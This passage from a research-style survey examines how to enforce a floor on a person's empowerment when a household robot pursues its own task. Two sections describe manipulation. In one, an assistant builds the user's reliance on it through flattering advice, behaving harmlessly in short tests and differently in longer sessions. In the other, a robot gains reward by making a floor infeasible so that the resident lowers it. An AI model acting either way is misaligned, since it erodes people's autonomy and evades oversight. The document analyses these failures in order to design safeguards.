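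When the floor cannot be met, the current state lies outside the shield's safe set and the list of permitted actions is empty. An earlier warning would be more useful. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (Hao, Liu and Xu, 2026) trains a signal that is zero exactly when the current policy will never cause a violation, provided the policy and the environment are deterministic. In its simplest form the signal is $\gamma^N$, where $N$ is the time until the first violation. If the heavy boxes will arrive in 30 days, the signal is already 0.74, although the resident still has 3 bits of empowerment. However, the signal applies only to the current policy, so a positive value may mean that the robot has a bad plan and a better one exists.

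### When the multiplier takes over

For a robot that stacks with probability $p$, the Lagrangian during the illness is

$$L=1+2p-\lambda(0.5+p).$$

Stacking more raises $L$ when $\lambda$ is below 2 and lowers it when $\lambda$ is above 2. If $\lambda$ starts at zero and each update raises it by 0.1 per bit of shortfall, it passes 2 after 14 updates, and from then on the robot always clears the hallway. The resident is still half a bit below the floor, so $\lambda$ keeps rising by 0.05 per update. After 1,000 updates it is about 51.

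With only two actions, the multiplier's growth doesn't change the robot's behaviour, because the robot already takes the action that gives the resident more empowerment. But suppose it could also abandon its work and spend all day at the resident's side, which earns no reward and raises empowerment from 1.5 to 1.51 bits. Once the multiplier passes 100, after about 2,000 updates, the robot gives up its whole task to gain that 0.01 bits. It has then become the empowerment maximiser that the floor was meant to avoid, and it again has an incentive to hand over useless switches.

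Ding, Huan and Ribeiro (2024), in *Resilient Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, observed this kind of takeover in a simulation. A robot had to spend minimum amounts of time in two areas and, subject to that, as much time as possible in a third. When they set minimums that no policy could meet, a standard constrained method produced a policy that spent no time in the third area, although time there was the robot's only source of reward.

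If each state has its own multiplier, the constraint overrides the task only in states where the floor cannot be met. According to *FAWAC* (2024), an infinite multiplier at a state directs the optimisation there towards reducing the constraint cost. This is preferable to a single multiplier that grows for every state, because the robot can still pursue its task on days when the resident is well.

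Very large multipliers also destabilise training. *Value constrained model-free continuous control* (2019) therefore reweights the reward and constraint terms so that their combined size stays bounded. A simple way to do this in the hallway example is to divide the Lagrangian by $1+\lambda$. This removes the instability, but the constraint still dominates at large multipliers. At a multiplier of 99, the task reward has only 1 per cent of the weight.

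### Minimising the shortfall first

A designer can instead make the order of priorities explicit. The robot first finds the smallest achievable shortfall, and then the highest reward among the policies that achieve it:

$$v^*=\min_\pi\,\max\{0,\ c-E(\pi)\},\qquad \max_\pi\ R(\pi)\ \ \text{subject to}\ \ E(\pi)\ge c-v^*.$$

During the illness, $v^*$ is 0.5 bits, so the robot clears the hallway every day and earns a reward of 1. When the floor can be met, $v^*$ is zero and the formula reduces to the original problem. For linear constraints, Grontas and colleagues prove that their algorithm converges to a solution of this kind.

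The person is then as close to the floor as any policy allows. But below the floor, this rule still prioritises any gain in empowerment over any amount of reward, so the robot would again stop working to gain the person a hundredth of a bit. The designer can prevent this by accepting a shortfall slightly larger than the smallest possible. With a tolerance of 0.05 bits, the robot keeps working and may stack on 4 per cent of days.

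The rule can produce odd behavior when a second requirement conflicts with the first. Grontas and colleagues simulated an agent that had to cross a grid of 625 cells under limits on collisions and travel time. When no policy could meet both limits, the agent mostly avoided obstacles and headed for the destination only if it was near. Under a tighter time limit, the agent appeared to choose at random between taking an unsafe route to the destination and wandering in a safe part of the grid.

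If the floor applies to every state, the designer also has to decide how to add up shortfalls over time. Zhang and colleagues, who developed the FAITH filter, maximise reward when some policy can stay safe and otherwise minimise the peak harm, which for empowerment would be

$$\min_\pi\ \max_t\ \big(c-\mathcal{E}(s_t)\big).$$

*Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) uses the same division for a policy trained on recorded data. When no action is safe, the FAITH filter's ideal choice has a predicted harm at most $D^2/\lambda$ above that of the least harmful action, where $D$ is the greatest distance between two actions and $\lambda$ is the weight on harm relative to the squared change in the proposed action. A simulated humanoid learned to give up its balance and fall away from a protected area after a strong push, without a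 specific reward for doing so.

Minimising the peak can leave a person below the floor for ever. Suppose a healthy resident moves into a house with a full hallway and has 1 bit. The robot needs a week to clear it, and during that week boxes fill the other rooms and leave the resident 0 bits. Clearing the hallway raises the peak shortfall from 1 bit to 2, so the robot never starts. Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, make this objection to peak-based methods, and they add that such methods can let any number of smaller violations accumulate. They minimise the discounted total instead:

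$$\min_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\max\{0,\ c-\mathcal{E}(s_t)\}\Big].$$

With $\gamma=0.99$, the discounted total shortfall is 100 if the robot leaves the boxes and about 13.6 if it clears them, so it clears them. With $\gamma=0.9$, the totals are 10 and 10.4, so it leaves them. Ganai and colleagues prove that, in a deterministic environment, a discount factor close enough to 1 makes the best policy return to safety whenever a return is possible. The resident still has a week with no options while the robot clears the boxes, and minimizing the total does not limit how bad that week may be.

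### Putting a price on the shortfall

The designer can also allow a shortfall $u$ and charge the robot for it:

$$\max_{\pi,\ u\ge0}\ R(\pi)-h(u)\quad\text{subject to}\quad E(\pi)\ge c-u.$$

The variable $u$ is called slack. A constant penalty per bit, $h(u)=\kappa u$, has the same effect as capping the multiplier at $\kappa$. The table gives the best policy for four values of $\kappa$.

| Price of a shortfall of $u$ bits | Healthy: days with boxes | Healthy: average empowerment | Ill: days with boxes | Ill: average empowerment |
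|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.5u$ | 50% | 2 bits | 100% | 0.5 bits |
| $3u$ | 50% | 2 bits | 0% | 1.5 bits |
| $u^2$ | 75% | 1.5 bits | 50% | 1 bit |
| $u+u^2$ | 50% | 2 bits | 0% | 1.5 bits |

With a cap of 1.5, the robot maintains the floor for a healthy resident, because it gives up only 1 unit of reward per bit of empowerment. During the illness it would have to give up 2 units per bit, so it accepts the penalty and stacks boxes every day. A designer who tested the cap only on healthy residents would miss this. A cap of 3 protects both residents and also stops the robot from abandoning its task to gain a hundredth of a bit at 100 units of reward per bit.

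*Viability of Future Actions* (2025) cites a theorem that a large enough fixed penalty gives the same solutions as a constraint on staying safe. *FAWAC* also proposes a finite penalty as an alternative to searching for the multiplier. The penalty has to be large enough for the worst circumstances the robot will face, and the designer may not know what those are.

In ordinary optimisation, slack is often a temporary device for finding a solution that needs none. *Resilient Control* (2020) makes it permanent, so that a system can keep operating through disruptions that put its requirements out of reach. Ding and colleagues bring this idea to reinforcement learning. Their algorithms adjust the policy, the multiplier and the relaxation together until the marginal cost of relaxing the constraint equals the marginal gain in reward:

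$$h'(u)=\lambda.$$

With the penalty $u^2$, the ill resident's floor falls to 1 bit and the multiplier stops at 2. But the healthy resident's floor also falls, from 2 bits to 1.5, although the robot could have met it in full. A quadratic penalty is almost zero for small relaxations, so the robot always relaxes the floor somewhat. Adding a penalty of 1 per bit removes the incentive to do so, as the last row of the table shows.

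Ding and colleagues need a Slater margin only for the relaxed problem, and relaxation can always create one, so the multiplier stays bounded. They prove that the average errors of one algorithm shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$ over $T$ updates. A second algorithm brings the last policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best after a number of updates proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$, if the penalty for relaxation is strongly convex and the best policies do not differ in how often they visit each state. In the task with three areas, the resilient policy divided its time among all of them and earned more reward than the standard method. Ding and colleagues leave sample-based learning and large state spaces to future work.

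The guarantee covers the relaxed floor $c-u$, which the designer learns only after training. How much control the person keeps therefore depends on the penalty chosen for relaxing the floor.

### Switching to a recovery policy

Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, train two policies. A task policy pursues reward, and a recovery policy takes over when the risk of a violation is too high:

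$$a_t=\begin{cases}a_t^{\text{task}} & \text{if } Q_{\text{risk}}(s_t,a_t^{\text{task}})\le\varepsilon,\\ a_t^{\text{rec}} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

$Q_{\text{risk}}$ is a learned estimate of the discounted probability of a future violation, and the recovery policy learns to reduce it. Training for both starts with recorded examples of violations. For a floor on empowerment, these would be examples of people losing their options, and they would have to come from a simulator or from past failures.

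Thananjeyan and colleagues measured the ratio of successful episodes to violations. In six simulated tasks, their method's ratio was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method. On a physical surgical robot that had to steer around obstacles, it was 3 times as high, with three training runs per method. In most tasks the recovery policy was already in control when violations occurred, so the system had detected the danger but could not escape it.

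The method helps the robot avoid a breach but offers little help after one. It counts every violation as 1 and assumes that the episode then ends. For the ill resident, who is below the floor every day, $Q_{\text{risk}}$ is 1 whatever the robot does, so the recovery policy is not trained to choose 1.5 bits over 0.5. To fix this, the designer could train the recovery policy to minimize the discounted total of the shortfall, as Ganai and colleagues do outside the safe region.

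### A floor relative to what is possible

Another design makes the floor a share $\rho$ of the best level that any policy could still achieve from the current state:

$$\mathcal{E}(s_t)\ \ge\ \rho\,\mathcal{E}_{\max}(s_t).$$

With $\rho=\tfrac23$, the floor is 2 bits for the healthy resident and 1 bit for the ill one. Some policy can always meet it, since the best policy achieves $\mathcal{E}_{\max}$. However, the floor falls with each loss of empowerment, including losses that the robot causes. If the robot orders the heavy boxes, the resident has 3 bits today, against a floor of 2. Tomorrow the most that any policy can achieve is 1 bit, so the floor is 0.67 bits and the resident is still above it. The robot has permanently removed two thirds of the resident's empowerment without breaching the floor. Smaller losses also accumulate. Five irreversible changes that each leave two thirds of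 the previous maximum reduce it from 3 bits to 0.4.

Fixing the floor at the resident's starting level would stop this, but illness would make that floor infeasible again. A comparison with a default avoids both problems:

$$\mathcal{E}(s_t)\ \ge\ \rho\,\mathcal{E}(s_t^{\text{default}}).$$

Here $s_t^{\text{default}}$ is the state the house and resident would now be in if the robot had followed a default policy, such as keeping the hallway clear, since its first day. The illness lowers both sides, while the heavy boxes lower only the left. This follows Chong and colleagues' principle that a constraint should cover only what the agent controls. The robot can always meet the floor by following the default from the start.

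This design depends on a model of what would have happened otherwise, which nobody can observe. If the robot caused the resident's illness but the model treats it as bad luck, the harm would not count against the robot. The design also protects the resident poorly if the default is badly chosen. For example, if the default is to do nothing, the floor may allow the robot to leave the back door shut even when the resident needs the robot to open it.

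### Stopping to ask

All of these rules let the designer choose a compromise that the resident may not want. An ill resident might prefer a robot that gets the housework done to an extra bit of empowerment that they are too tired to use. The robot could therefore stop and ask whenever

$$\min_\pi\ \max_t\ \big(c-\mathcal{E}(s_t)\big)>0,$$

that is, whenever even the best policy leads to a breach. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest something similar, with a human supervisor taking over where a recovery policy is hard to learn.

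Asking the resident takes time and doesn't guarantee any number of bits. The test is positive as soon as a breach is unavoidable, which may be weeks before it happens, so the resident may still have time to decide. But a resident who has just had an accident may be unable to answer, and the robot needs a rule to follow in the meantime. Keeping the shortfall within a tolerance of the smallest possible is a reasonable choice because it preserves most of what the resident could later want back.

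The robot may also gain from having to ask for a lower floor. Suppose the resident agrees to a floor of 1 bit whenever 2 bits are impossible. A robot under a strict 2-bit floor earns a reward of 1 a day, but if it orders the heavy boxes and the resident then lowers the floor, it earns 3. Training would reward the robot for making the 2-bit floor infeasible. A shield based on the safe set blocks the order while that floor is still feasible. Without a shield, the designer could cap the robot's reward at 1 a day after any breach it caused, so that it gains nothing from the lower floor.

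## What if the estimate of a person's options is noisy or wrong?

In a real house, the designer has to estimate the resident's empowerment from records or a simulator, and every method of enforcing the floor relies on that estimate. An estimate that is too low makes the robot give up some reward, while one that is too high lets the robot push the resident's empowerment below the floor without failing any check.

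### Counting overstates control

The simplest estimate comes from counting. The designer records what the resident tried to do on each of $n$ days and where they ended up, treats the observed frequencies as probabilities, and computes the mutual information. The result tends to be too high. A small sample usually looks less varied than its source, so the estimated entropy of a variable with $K$ possible values is too low by about $(K-1)/2n$. Bâ (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information*, applies this to the identity

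$$I(A;S')=H(A)+H(S')-H(A,S').$$

With $r$ actions and $s$ outcomes there are $rs$ combinations, so the joint entropy has the largest error. The identity subtracts it, which makes the mutual information too high by about

$$\frac{(r-1)(s-1)}{2n}.$$

This is in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms, and dividing by 0.693 converts it to bits.

Suppose the doors in the house open and shut at random, so the resident's choice among eight places doesn't affect where they end up. The true value is 0 bits, but after 100 days of records the counting estimate averages about 0.35 bits. The error grows quickly with the horizon. Over two days there are 64 possible sequences of choices and 64 possible outcomes. Even with 1,000 recorded pairs of days, the estimate averages about 2.2 bits, so a person with no control would usually pass a 2-bit floor.

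The error is much smaller when the resident is in control. If they always reach the place they choose, only eight of the 64 combinations of choice and place occur, and after 100 days the estimate averages 2.95 bits instead of 3. Lorenz, Engel and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling bias corrections for discrete and Gaussian partial information decompositions*, found the same pattern in simulated neurons, with a larger upward bias when the true information was lower. Counting therefore overestimates empowerment most for the people a floor should protect. Lorenz and colleagues also point out that averaging over many subjects reduces random error but not bias. A company that averaged over a thousand houses with random doors would still get 0.35 bits.

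If the designer records a fixed number of trials of each action, the estimated channel is correct on average. Even after maximising over the resident's choices, empowerment is a convex function of the channel, so its average estimate is at least as high as the true value.

An upward bias in the estimate makes a floor on empowerment looser, because the estimate can meet the floor when the true value is below it. The same bias is harmless when a constraint keeps information low. *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* (2026) recommends a counting estimate for a fairness constraint partly because it tends to overstate dependence, which makes the constraint stricter.

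One remedy is to subtract the predicted bias, which Bâ proves does not increase the random error in large samples. However, according to *Ranking by Dependence* (2012), the simple formula for the bias is right only if every combination of the two variables occurs in the data. In the two-day example, 1,000 records cannot cover 4,096 combinations, and the formula predicts a bias of 2.9 bits when the actual bias is 2.2. In this case, subtracting the predicted bias makes the estimate of empowerment too low, which is the safer error when enforcing a minimum.

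Corrections can greatly reduce the data needed. *A toolbox for the fast information analysis* presents software for brain recordings and tests two more elaborate corrections in a simulation. With them, the estimates became accurate at about three trials of each stimulus per possible response, compared with about 100 without correction. At the same ratios, a house with eight choices and eight places would need about 190 days of records instead of 6,400. The paper also tests estimating the bias by resampling the data and then subtracting it, which severely underestimated the information. Although this is a fault in neuroscience, it would be a safe error when enforcing a floor, because the person's true empowerment would be higher than the estimate.

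### Estimates that err low

Counting is impractical for a robot that sees the house through cameras, because almost every image is different. Designers instead train a neural network to score how well an action fits an outcome, and put the scores into a formula whose true average is a lower bound on the mutual information. A poor network can therefore make this average too low but not too high, and improving the network brings it closer to the mutual information. Testing only some ways of choosing actions can also make the estimate too low.

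A common version is InfoNCE, a contrastive method. The network sees one outcome $s'$ with the action that really preceded it, $a_1$, and $K-1$ actions drawn at random, and it learns to give the real one the highest score $f$:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\log_2\frac{f(a_1,s')}{\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K f(a_k,s')}\Big]\ \le\ \min\{\log_2K,\ I(A;S')\}.$$

With $K=4$, the average score can't exceed 2 bits, no matter how much control the person has. The true value for the clear hallway is 3 bits, but a perfect network would average 1.64 bits with $K=4$, 2.25 with $K=8$ and 2.92 with $K=64$. A designer who used $K=4$ would wrongly conclude that no policy meets a 2-bit floor.

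Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, argue that InfoNCE is unsuitable as a direct estimate because it stays below the true information for any finite $K$. They also state a tighter limit, under which the estimate can be at most 1.19 bits for $K=4$ and 1.93 for $K=64$ when the true information is 2 bits. That limit can't hold in general, because a person who picks evenly among four places and always gets there has exactly 2 bits, and a perfect network's estimate would average 1.32 bits for $K=4$ and 1.97 for $K=64$. Their modified method adds a class in which all $K$ actions are random, which greatly reduces the bias in their tests. But the modified estimate is not a lower bound, so it can also be too high.

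Even a formula that is a lower bound in theory can give too high a number in practice. The Donsker–Varadhan bound, which several methods use, is

$$I(A;S')\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{\text{real pairs}}[f]-\ln\mathbb{E}_{\text{shuffled pairs}}\big[e^{f}\big].$$

McAllester and Stratos (2018) explain in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* that very rare pairs can dominate the second average. If the sample contains none of them, the subtracted term is too small and the estimate is too high. Overfitting can also make the estimate too high, because a network can memorise its training pairs. *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (2025) points out that researchers often test these estimators with fresh data at every training step, which hides the problem.

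McAllester and Stratos also prove a limit on every method. Suppose a procedure takes $N\ge50$ samples and returns a number that is below the true mutual information with 99 per cent confidence, whatever the distribution. Then, with a probability of at least 96 per cent, that number is no higher than

$$2\ln N+5\ \text{nats}.$$

With 50 samples this is about 18 bits, so the theorem doesn't prevent the designer from certifying a floor of 2 bits. But it matters over long horizons, because a floor of 2 bits a day becomes 60 bits if the horizon is a month and the outcome is the full record of where the resident went. Certifying 60 bits without further assumptions would take at least 88 million recorded months, so the designer would have to assume something about the house, for example that each day depends only on the state that morning.

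For a few bits, a much simpler test gives a valid lower bound. Suppose the designer picks one of the eight places at random, asks the resident to go there, and repeats this in independent trials. If the resident fails with probability $e$, Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, guarantees at least

$$3-h(e)-e\log_2 7\ \text{bits},$$

where $h(e)$ is the entropy of a coin that comes up heads with probability $e$. Twenty trials without a failure show with 95 per cent confidence that $e$ is below 14 per cent, which is enough to certify 2 bits. A hundred trials without a failure certify 2.7 bits. The test is cheap because someone has already listed the places that matter.

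Without such a list, no estimator is reliable everywhere. *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese and colleagues, 2026) compared three classes of method and found that each was the best in some settings. One barrier it analyses is that the number of samples needed can grow exponentially with the true information. *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2020) compared lower-bound estimates of empowerment with known values for simulated physical systems. The estimates approached the true values in simple systems but not in more complicated ones. Zhao and colleagues instead learn a representation in which outcomes depend linearly on actions plus Gaussian noise, then compute the capacity directly. Their method needed less data and was more stable, but it can overestimate or underestimate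 empowerment if the learned representation is wrong.

### Choosing the plan that looks best

Even an unbiased estimate becomes biased when a robot uses it to choose among plans. Suppose each estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1 bit. A plan that leaves the resident 1 bit then passes a 2-bit floor 16 per cent of the time. If the robot independently estimates ten such plans, at least one passes 82 per cent of the time. The highest of the ten estimates averages about 2.5 bits. A robot that maximises reward will take any stacking plan that passes.

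The designer could add a margin by requiring an estimate of at least 3.5 bits instead of 2. The chance that at least one of the ten bad plans passes then falls to 6 per cent, but the clear hallway, with a true value of 3 bits, fails 69 per cent of the time. Repeating the measurement works better because it reduces the error for both good and bad plans.

| Estimate and threshold | One 1-bit plan passes | At least one of ten 1-bit plans passes | The 3-bit plan fails |
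|---|---|---|---|
| One measurement, 2 bits | 16% | 82% | 16% |
| One measurement, 3.5 bits | 0.6% | 6% | 69% |
| Average of 4, 2 bits | 2.3% | 21% | 2.3% |
| Average of 4, 2.5 bits | 0.1% | 1.3% | 16% |
| Average of 16, 2 bits | 0.003% | 0.03% | 0.003% |

Training makes the problem worse because a learning algorithm may try millions of policies. With a million independent 1-bit plans, each measured once, the threshold would have to be about 6.3 bits to keep the chance of accepting a bad one at 6 per cent. That is more than twice what the clear hallway offers. Real plans resemble one another, so their errors are partly shared and the effective number of plans is smaller. But repeated measurement does not remove shared errors. If the simulator makes the boxes too light, all sixteen measurements of a plan will contain that error, and so will their average.

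A designer can also measure the chosen plan again with new data. In the example with ten bad plans, the robot's choice passes a second test only 16 per cent of the time, which cuts the overall risk from 82 to 13 per cent. But if the robot may offer another plan after each rejection, the risk rises to 22 per cent, because the second test has become part of the selection.

### Tightening the floor

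If the designer knows that no estimate is off by more than $m$ bits, they can guarantee a true value of at least $c$ by requiring the robot to keep the estimate at or above $c+m$. This is called constraint tightening, and it reduces the Slater margin.

In the hallway with an average floor, raising the threshold from 2 to 2.5 bits lowers the permitted share of stacking from 50 to 25 per cent and the average reward from 2 to 1.5. It also halves the Slater margin, which doubles the limit on the multiplier. The estimate for even the best policy, which keeps the hallway clear, could be as low as $3-m$, so that policy is certain to pass only if $3-m\ge 2+m$. The designer can therefore tolerate an error of at most half a bit, which is half the original Slater margin.

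Tightening also explains why a guarantee of no violation takes more data than a guarantee of a small one. Liu and colleagues study a robot that learns how its actions change the state while it acts. Their algorithm treats poorly explored actions as safer than they look, to encourage exploration. To guarantee no violation, it compensates with a stricter limit than the designer's. If small violations are acceptable, it uses a slightly looser limit instead. With $S$ states, $A$ actions, $H$ steps per episode, a permitted error $\varepsilon$ and a Slater margin $\zeta$ over the whole episode, the numbers of episodes grow as

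$$\underbrace{\frac{SAH^3}{\varepsilon^2}}_{\text{violation of at most }\varepsilon}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\underbrace{\frac{SAH^5}{\varepsilon^2\zeta^2}}_{\text{no violation}},$$

ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The second is larger by a factor of $H^2/\zeta^2$. If each blocked day in the hallway has a cost of 1, a 2-bit floor allows a cost of $H/2$ and has a margin of $H/2$, so the factor is 4.

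The proof assumes that the designer knows the cost of every action in every state, although Liu and colleagues note that the result extends easily to costs the robot has to learn. Either way, the data have to be right on average. Collecting more episodes doesn't remove bias from the estimate of the person's empowerment, so the designer has to bound that bias separately and add the bound to the threshold.

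### When the robot cannot see the whole house

A robot may also be unsure what state the house is in. Its camera may not show whether someone has locked the back door, so the robot has to infer this from what it saw earlier. The best policy can depend on the entire history, which soon becomes too long to handle.

Zaccaria, Jordan and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, keep only a window of the last $l$ actions and the observations around them. Each possible window counts as a state of an ordinary CMDP. They assume that old information fades: if two histories lead to different beliefs about the house, each further action and observation shrinks the difference by a factor of at least $1-\kappa$. For costs between 0 and 1 per step, the discounted cost in the window model is then within

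$$\delta(l)=\frac{2(1-\kappa)^l}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

of the true cost. Tightening the limit by $\delta(l)$ ensures that any policy that is feasible in the window model is also feasible in the house, and the Slater margin has to exceed $2\delta(l)$, just as it had to be twice the error in the hallway.

Suppose $\gamma=0.9$, each blocked day has a cost of 1, and the average floor is 2 bits. The total discounted cost may then be at most 5, and the margin is also 5. If each day's observation halves the disagreement, a seven-day window is enough, and the tightened limit lowers the best average reward from 2 to about 1.7. If each day's observation removes only 5 per cent of the disagreement, the window must cover 86 days. With two possible observations and two actions a day, there are about 33,000 possible seven-day windows. There are far too many 86-day windows to enumerate.

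The assumption also rules out the most dangerous case for a floor on empowerment. Suppose the robot orders the heavy boxes. A robot that remembers the order and one that has forgotten it have different beliefs, and nothing either can observe in the house brings those beliefs closer together until the boxes arrive. The fading rate $\kappa$ is then zero, so the theorem gives no guarantee. The designer would have to record such orders as part of the state instead of relying on recent observations.

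Zaccaria and colleagues train their policies with a multiplier. Their guarantee covers the average violation over training, so the last policy may still fail to meet the floor. They tested the algorithm in small grid worlds, where it converged for several window lengths.

### When the person comes to rely on advice

More data cannot correct a wrong model of the person. If half of the eight places are upstairs and the model wrongly treats the resident as able to climb stairs, a simulator will give a precise estimate of 3 bits when the true figure is 2. The model may also start out right and become wrong because of the assistant.

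Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, analyses an assistant that can only give advice. Let $w_t$ be the share of the person's behaviour that follows the advice at time $t$. The next state is then a mixture,

$$s_{t+1}\sim(1-w_t)\,T_0(\cdot\mid s_t)+w_t\,D(\cdot\mid s_t,m_t),$$

where $T_0$ describes what happens when the person acts on their own and $D$ what happens when they follow message $m_t$. Reliance grows with use and fades at a rate $\phi$:

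$$w_{t+1}=(1-\phi)\,w_t+\eta(m_t)\,(1-w_t).$$

The number $\eta(m)$ measures how much a message builds reliance, and it might be high for flattering messages. Oberman's example is a driver who starts by checking an app's directions and a year later can no longer find the way without it.

Oberman measures the person's power by what they can guarantee for themselves no matter what the assistant says. If the assistant can recommend anything the person could have done anyway, then whatever the person's goals, this guarantee never rises as $w$ grows.

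Certifying the assistant before deployment does not restrict it if the designer checks only that $w_0$ is small and that no message can shift the person's behaviour by more than the current $w_t$. Here $w_t$ is the share of the person's behaviour that follows the advice, and it starts at a low value, $w_0$. Every possible message passes the second check because advice acts only through this share, and $w_t$ can still rise after certification. Oberman proves that any limit on the loss must take into account how far ahead the assistant plans, because $w_0$ alone is not enough to establish one.

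In Oberman's model, the assistant has a reason to build reliance only if that horizon is long enough. Its reward is the user's approval, which rises by 1 for each unit of $w$. A message that builds reliance lowers immediate approval by 0.1 and closes 1 per cent of the gap between $w$ and 1. Reliance does not fade. With $\gamma=0.95$ and no limit on the length of the relationship, the best policy sends 64 such messages in a row and stops when $w$ reaches about 47 per cent. With $\gamma=0.99$, it continues until $w$ reaches about 90 per cent. If $\gamma$ is below 0.91, it sends no such messages.

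Now suppose a memory wipe resets $w$ to zero after every $\tau$ rounds. A message in the first round raises $w$ by 0.01 in each of the remaining $\tau-1$ rounds, so its total benefit is

$$0.01\sum_{t=1}^{\tau-1}0.95^t=0.19\,\big(1-0.95^{\tau-1}\big).$$

For fifteen rounds this is 0.097, just below the cost of 0.1. For sixteen rounds it is 0.102, so building reliance gives a net gain. An assistant that is harmless in fifteen-round tests could therefore behave differently in longer sessions. The harm doesn't rise sharply at sixteen rounds, because the best policy sends only one such message per session and $w$ reaches 1 per cent.

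In terms of bits, suppose the resident can reach all eight places, but whenever they follow the robot's advice they end up in the kitchen. For $w$ above about 0.22, their empowerment is

$$(1-w)\log_2 7.$$

It falls below 2 bits when $w$ exceeds 29 per cent, which takes 34 reliance-building messages. When $w$ is 47 per cent, it is 1.48 bits.

A monitor could miss this because, in Oberman's model, a message can build reliance while recommending exactly what the person would have done anyway. The resident still gets to every place they choose, so the measured empowerment stays at 3 bits. If the advice later changes to "go to the kitchen", the measured empowerment immediately drops to 1.48 bits. Measuring empowerment under the worst advice the robot could give would show the decline as reliance builds, but the designer would need a good estimate of $w$.

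Oberman compares two safeguards that do not depend on the conversation. A cap that keeps $w$ below a fixed level limits what the person can no longer guarantee, but it does not undo damage. Even with a cap of 5 per cent, a robot that recommends ordering the heavy boxes every day would succeed in half of households within 14 days. A reset every fifteen rounds removes the incentive to build reliance, but an assistant that built it anyway could still bring $w$ to 13 per cent within a session. Both safeguards reduce useful help, and neither stops people from losing skills they no longer practise.

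The theorems apply to a deliberately simple model. It represents all of a person's reliance with a single number, assumes the person never uses advice to form their own plan, and uses values of 0.1 and 1 per cent that did not come from experiments. The sixteen-round threshold is therefore not a recommendation for real products. The argument against one-off certification assumes only that reliance can grow with use and that the assistant benefits when it does.

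### Checking the floor after deployment

If the person can change, the designer has to keep measuring. Suppose daily estimates are unbiased and again have independent errors of 1 bit. A four-day average would mistake a clear hallway for a permanently blocked one 2.3 per cent of the time, and make the opposite mistake equally often. With 91 such periods in a year, a robot that keeps the hallway clear would set off at least one false alarm in 88 per cent of years. Averaging over 16 days cuts that to less than 0.1 per cent of years, but a blocked hallway can then go unnoticed for more than two weeks. If the loss would be permanent, an alarm comes too late, so the check has to happen before the action.

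The resident's ordinary behaviour is a poor source of data for this. The estimator in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, for example, would learn nothing about the back door from a resident who always goes to the kitchen. The designer could have the robot check the routes itself. To measure reliance, the robot could withhold its advice on randomly chosen days, which would also show whether the resident can still manage without it. Both tests have drawbacks, and the resident should be able to refuse them.

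A new resident raises the same difficulty, because the robot has to learn about them while keeping their empowerment above the minimum. In *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety*, Ni and Kamgarpour (2026) start training in a simulator, where the algorithm samples many versions of the task and learns a near-optimal policy for each distinct kind. It also learns one cautious policy that meets the constraint in all of them. In the real world, it starts with the cautious policy and gradually mixes in the near-optimal ones as it learns which version it is facing.

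The robot has room for this learning because the cautious policy leaves the resident more than the minimum of 2 bits. In the hallway, the cautious policy keeps the way clear and leaves 3 bits. A policy that the robot has never tried with this resident might leave them 0 bits. The robot can still use it with a probability of one third, because the average is then at least 2 bits. As the estimates improve, the robot can raise that probability.

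Ni and Kamgarpour prove that, with high probability, every policy their method uses in the real world satisfies the constraint. The number of real-world samples it needs grows as $\mathcal{C}/\varepsilon^2$, where $\mathcal{C}$ measures how varied the tasks are. For a robot that learns from scratch, $\mathcal{C}$ is replaced by a factor that grows with the numbers of states and actions and can be far larger. They also prove a matching lower bound, so no method can do much better in general. In a grid world with unknown test tasks, their method learned faster than the alternatives while staying within the constraint.

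However, the constraint is again on an expected total. The algorithm uses mixture policies, so a particular resident could get the policy that leaves them 0 bits. The guarantee also covers only residents who resemble those in the simulator, and it holds only if a single policy exceeds the floor by some margin for all of them. If illness limits even one resident to 1.5 bits, no policy can meet that condition for a 2-bit floor. The designer would then have to identify such residents before the robot starts work and give them a different floor.

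## How close have experiments come to enforcing such a floor?

No published experiment appears to have trained an assistant under an enforced floor on a person's empowerment. Researchers have instead rewarded assistants for raising a person's empowerment, without setting a minimum, or balanced an agent's own empowerment against its performance on a task. These experiments provide test environments and ways to measure empowerment, and some show how a floor could fail.

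### Assistants rewarded for a person's empowerment

In 2020, *AvE* added a bonus for the person's empowerment to a task reward and tested the result on people:

$$R = R_{\text{task}} + w\,\mathcal{E}_{\text{human}}.$$

The task was Lunar Lander, a video game in which a pilot steers a spacecraft to a landing site. A trained copilot could change the pilot's commands but could not see where the site was. The weight $w$ stayed fixed during training. The researchers tried values from 0.00001 to 10 with simulated pilots and chose 0.001, which worked best. Twenty people then played 50 rounds with this copilot and 50 with one trained without the bonus. They landed successfully in 33 per cent of rounds with the bonus and 17 per cent without it.

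When the bonus was weighted too heavily, the copilot overrode the pilot and hovered. A floor might prevent this, because the copilot would gain nothing from extra stability once the pilot had enough control. We can't tell from this study, because the researchers set no minimum and did not measure the bonus in bits. To save time, they used the variance of the lander's final positions in ten random simulated flights. Variance grows with distance, so two doors 10 metres apart have 100 times the variance of two doors 1 metre apart, even though each pair gives a person 1 bit of empowerment. Like an entropy floor, a minimum on variance could be met while the person has no control at all, as with the secretly rewired buttons.

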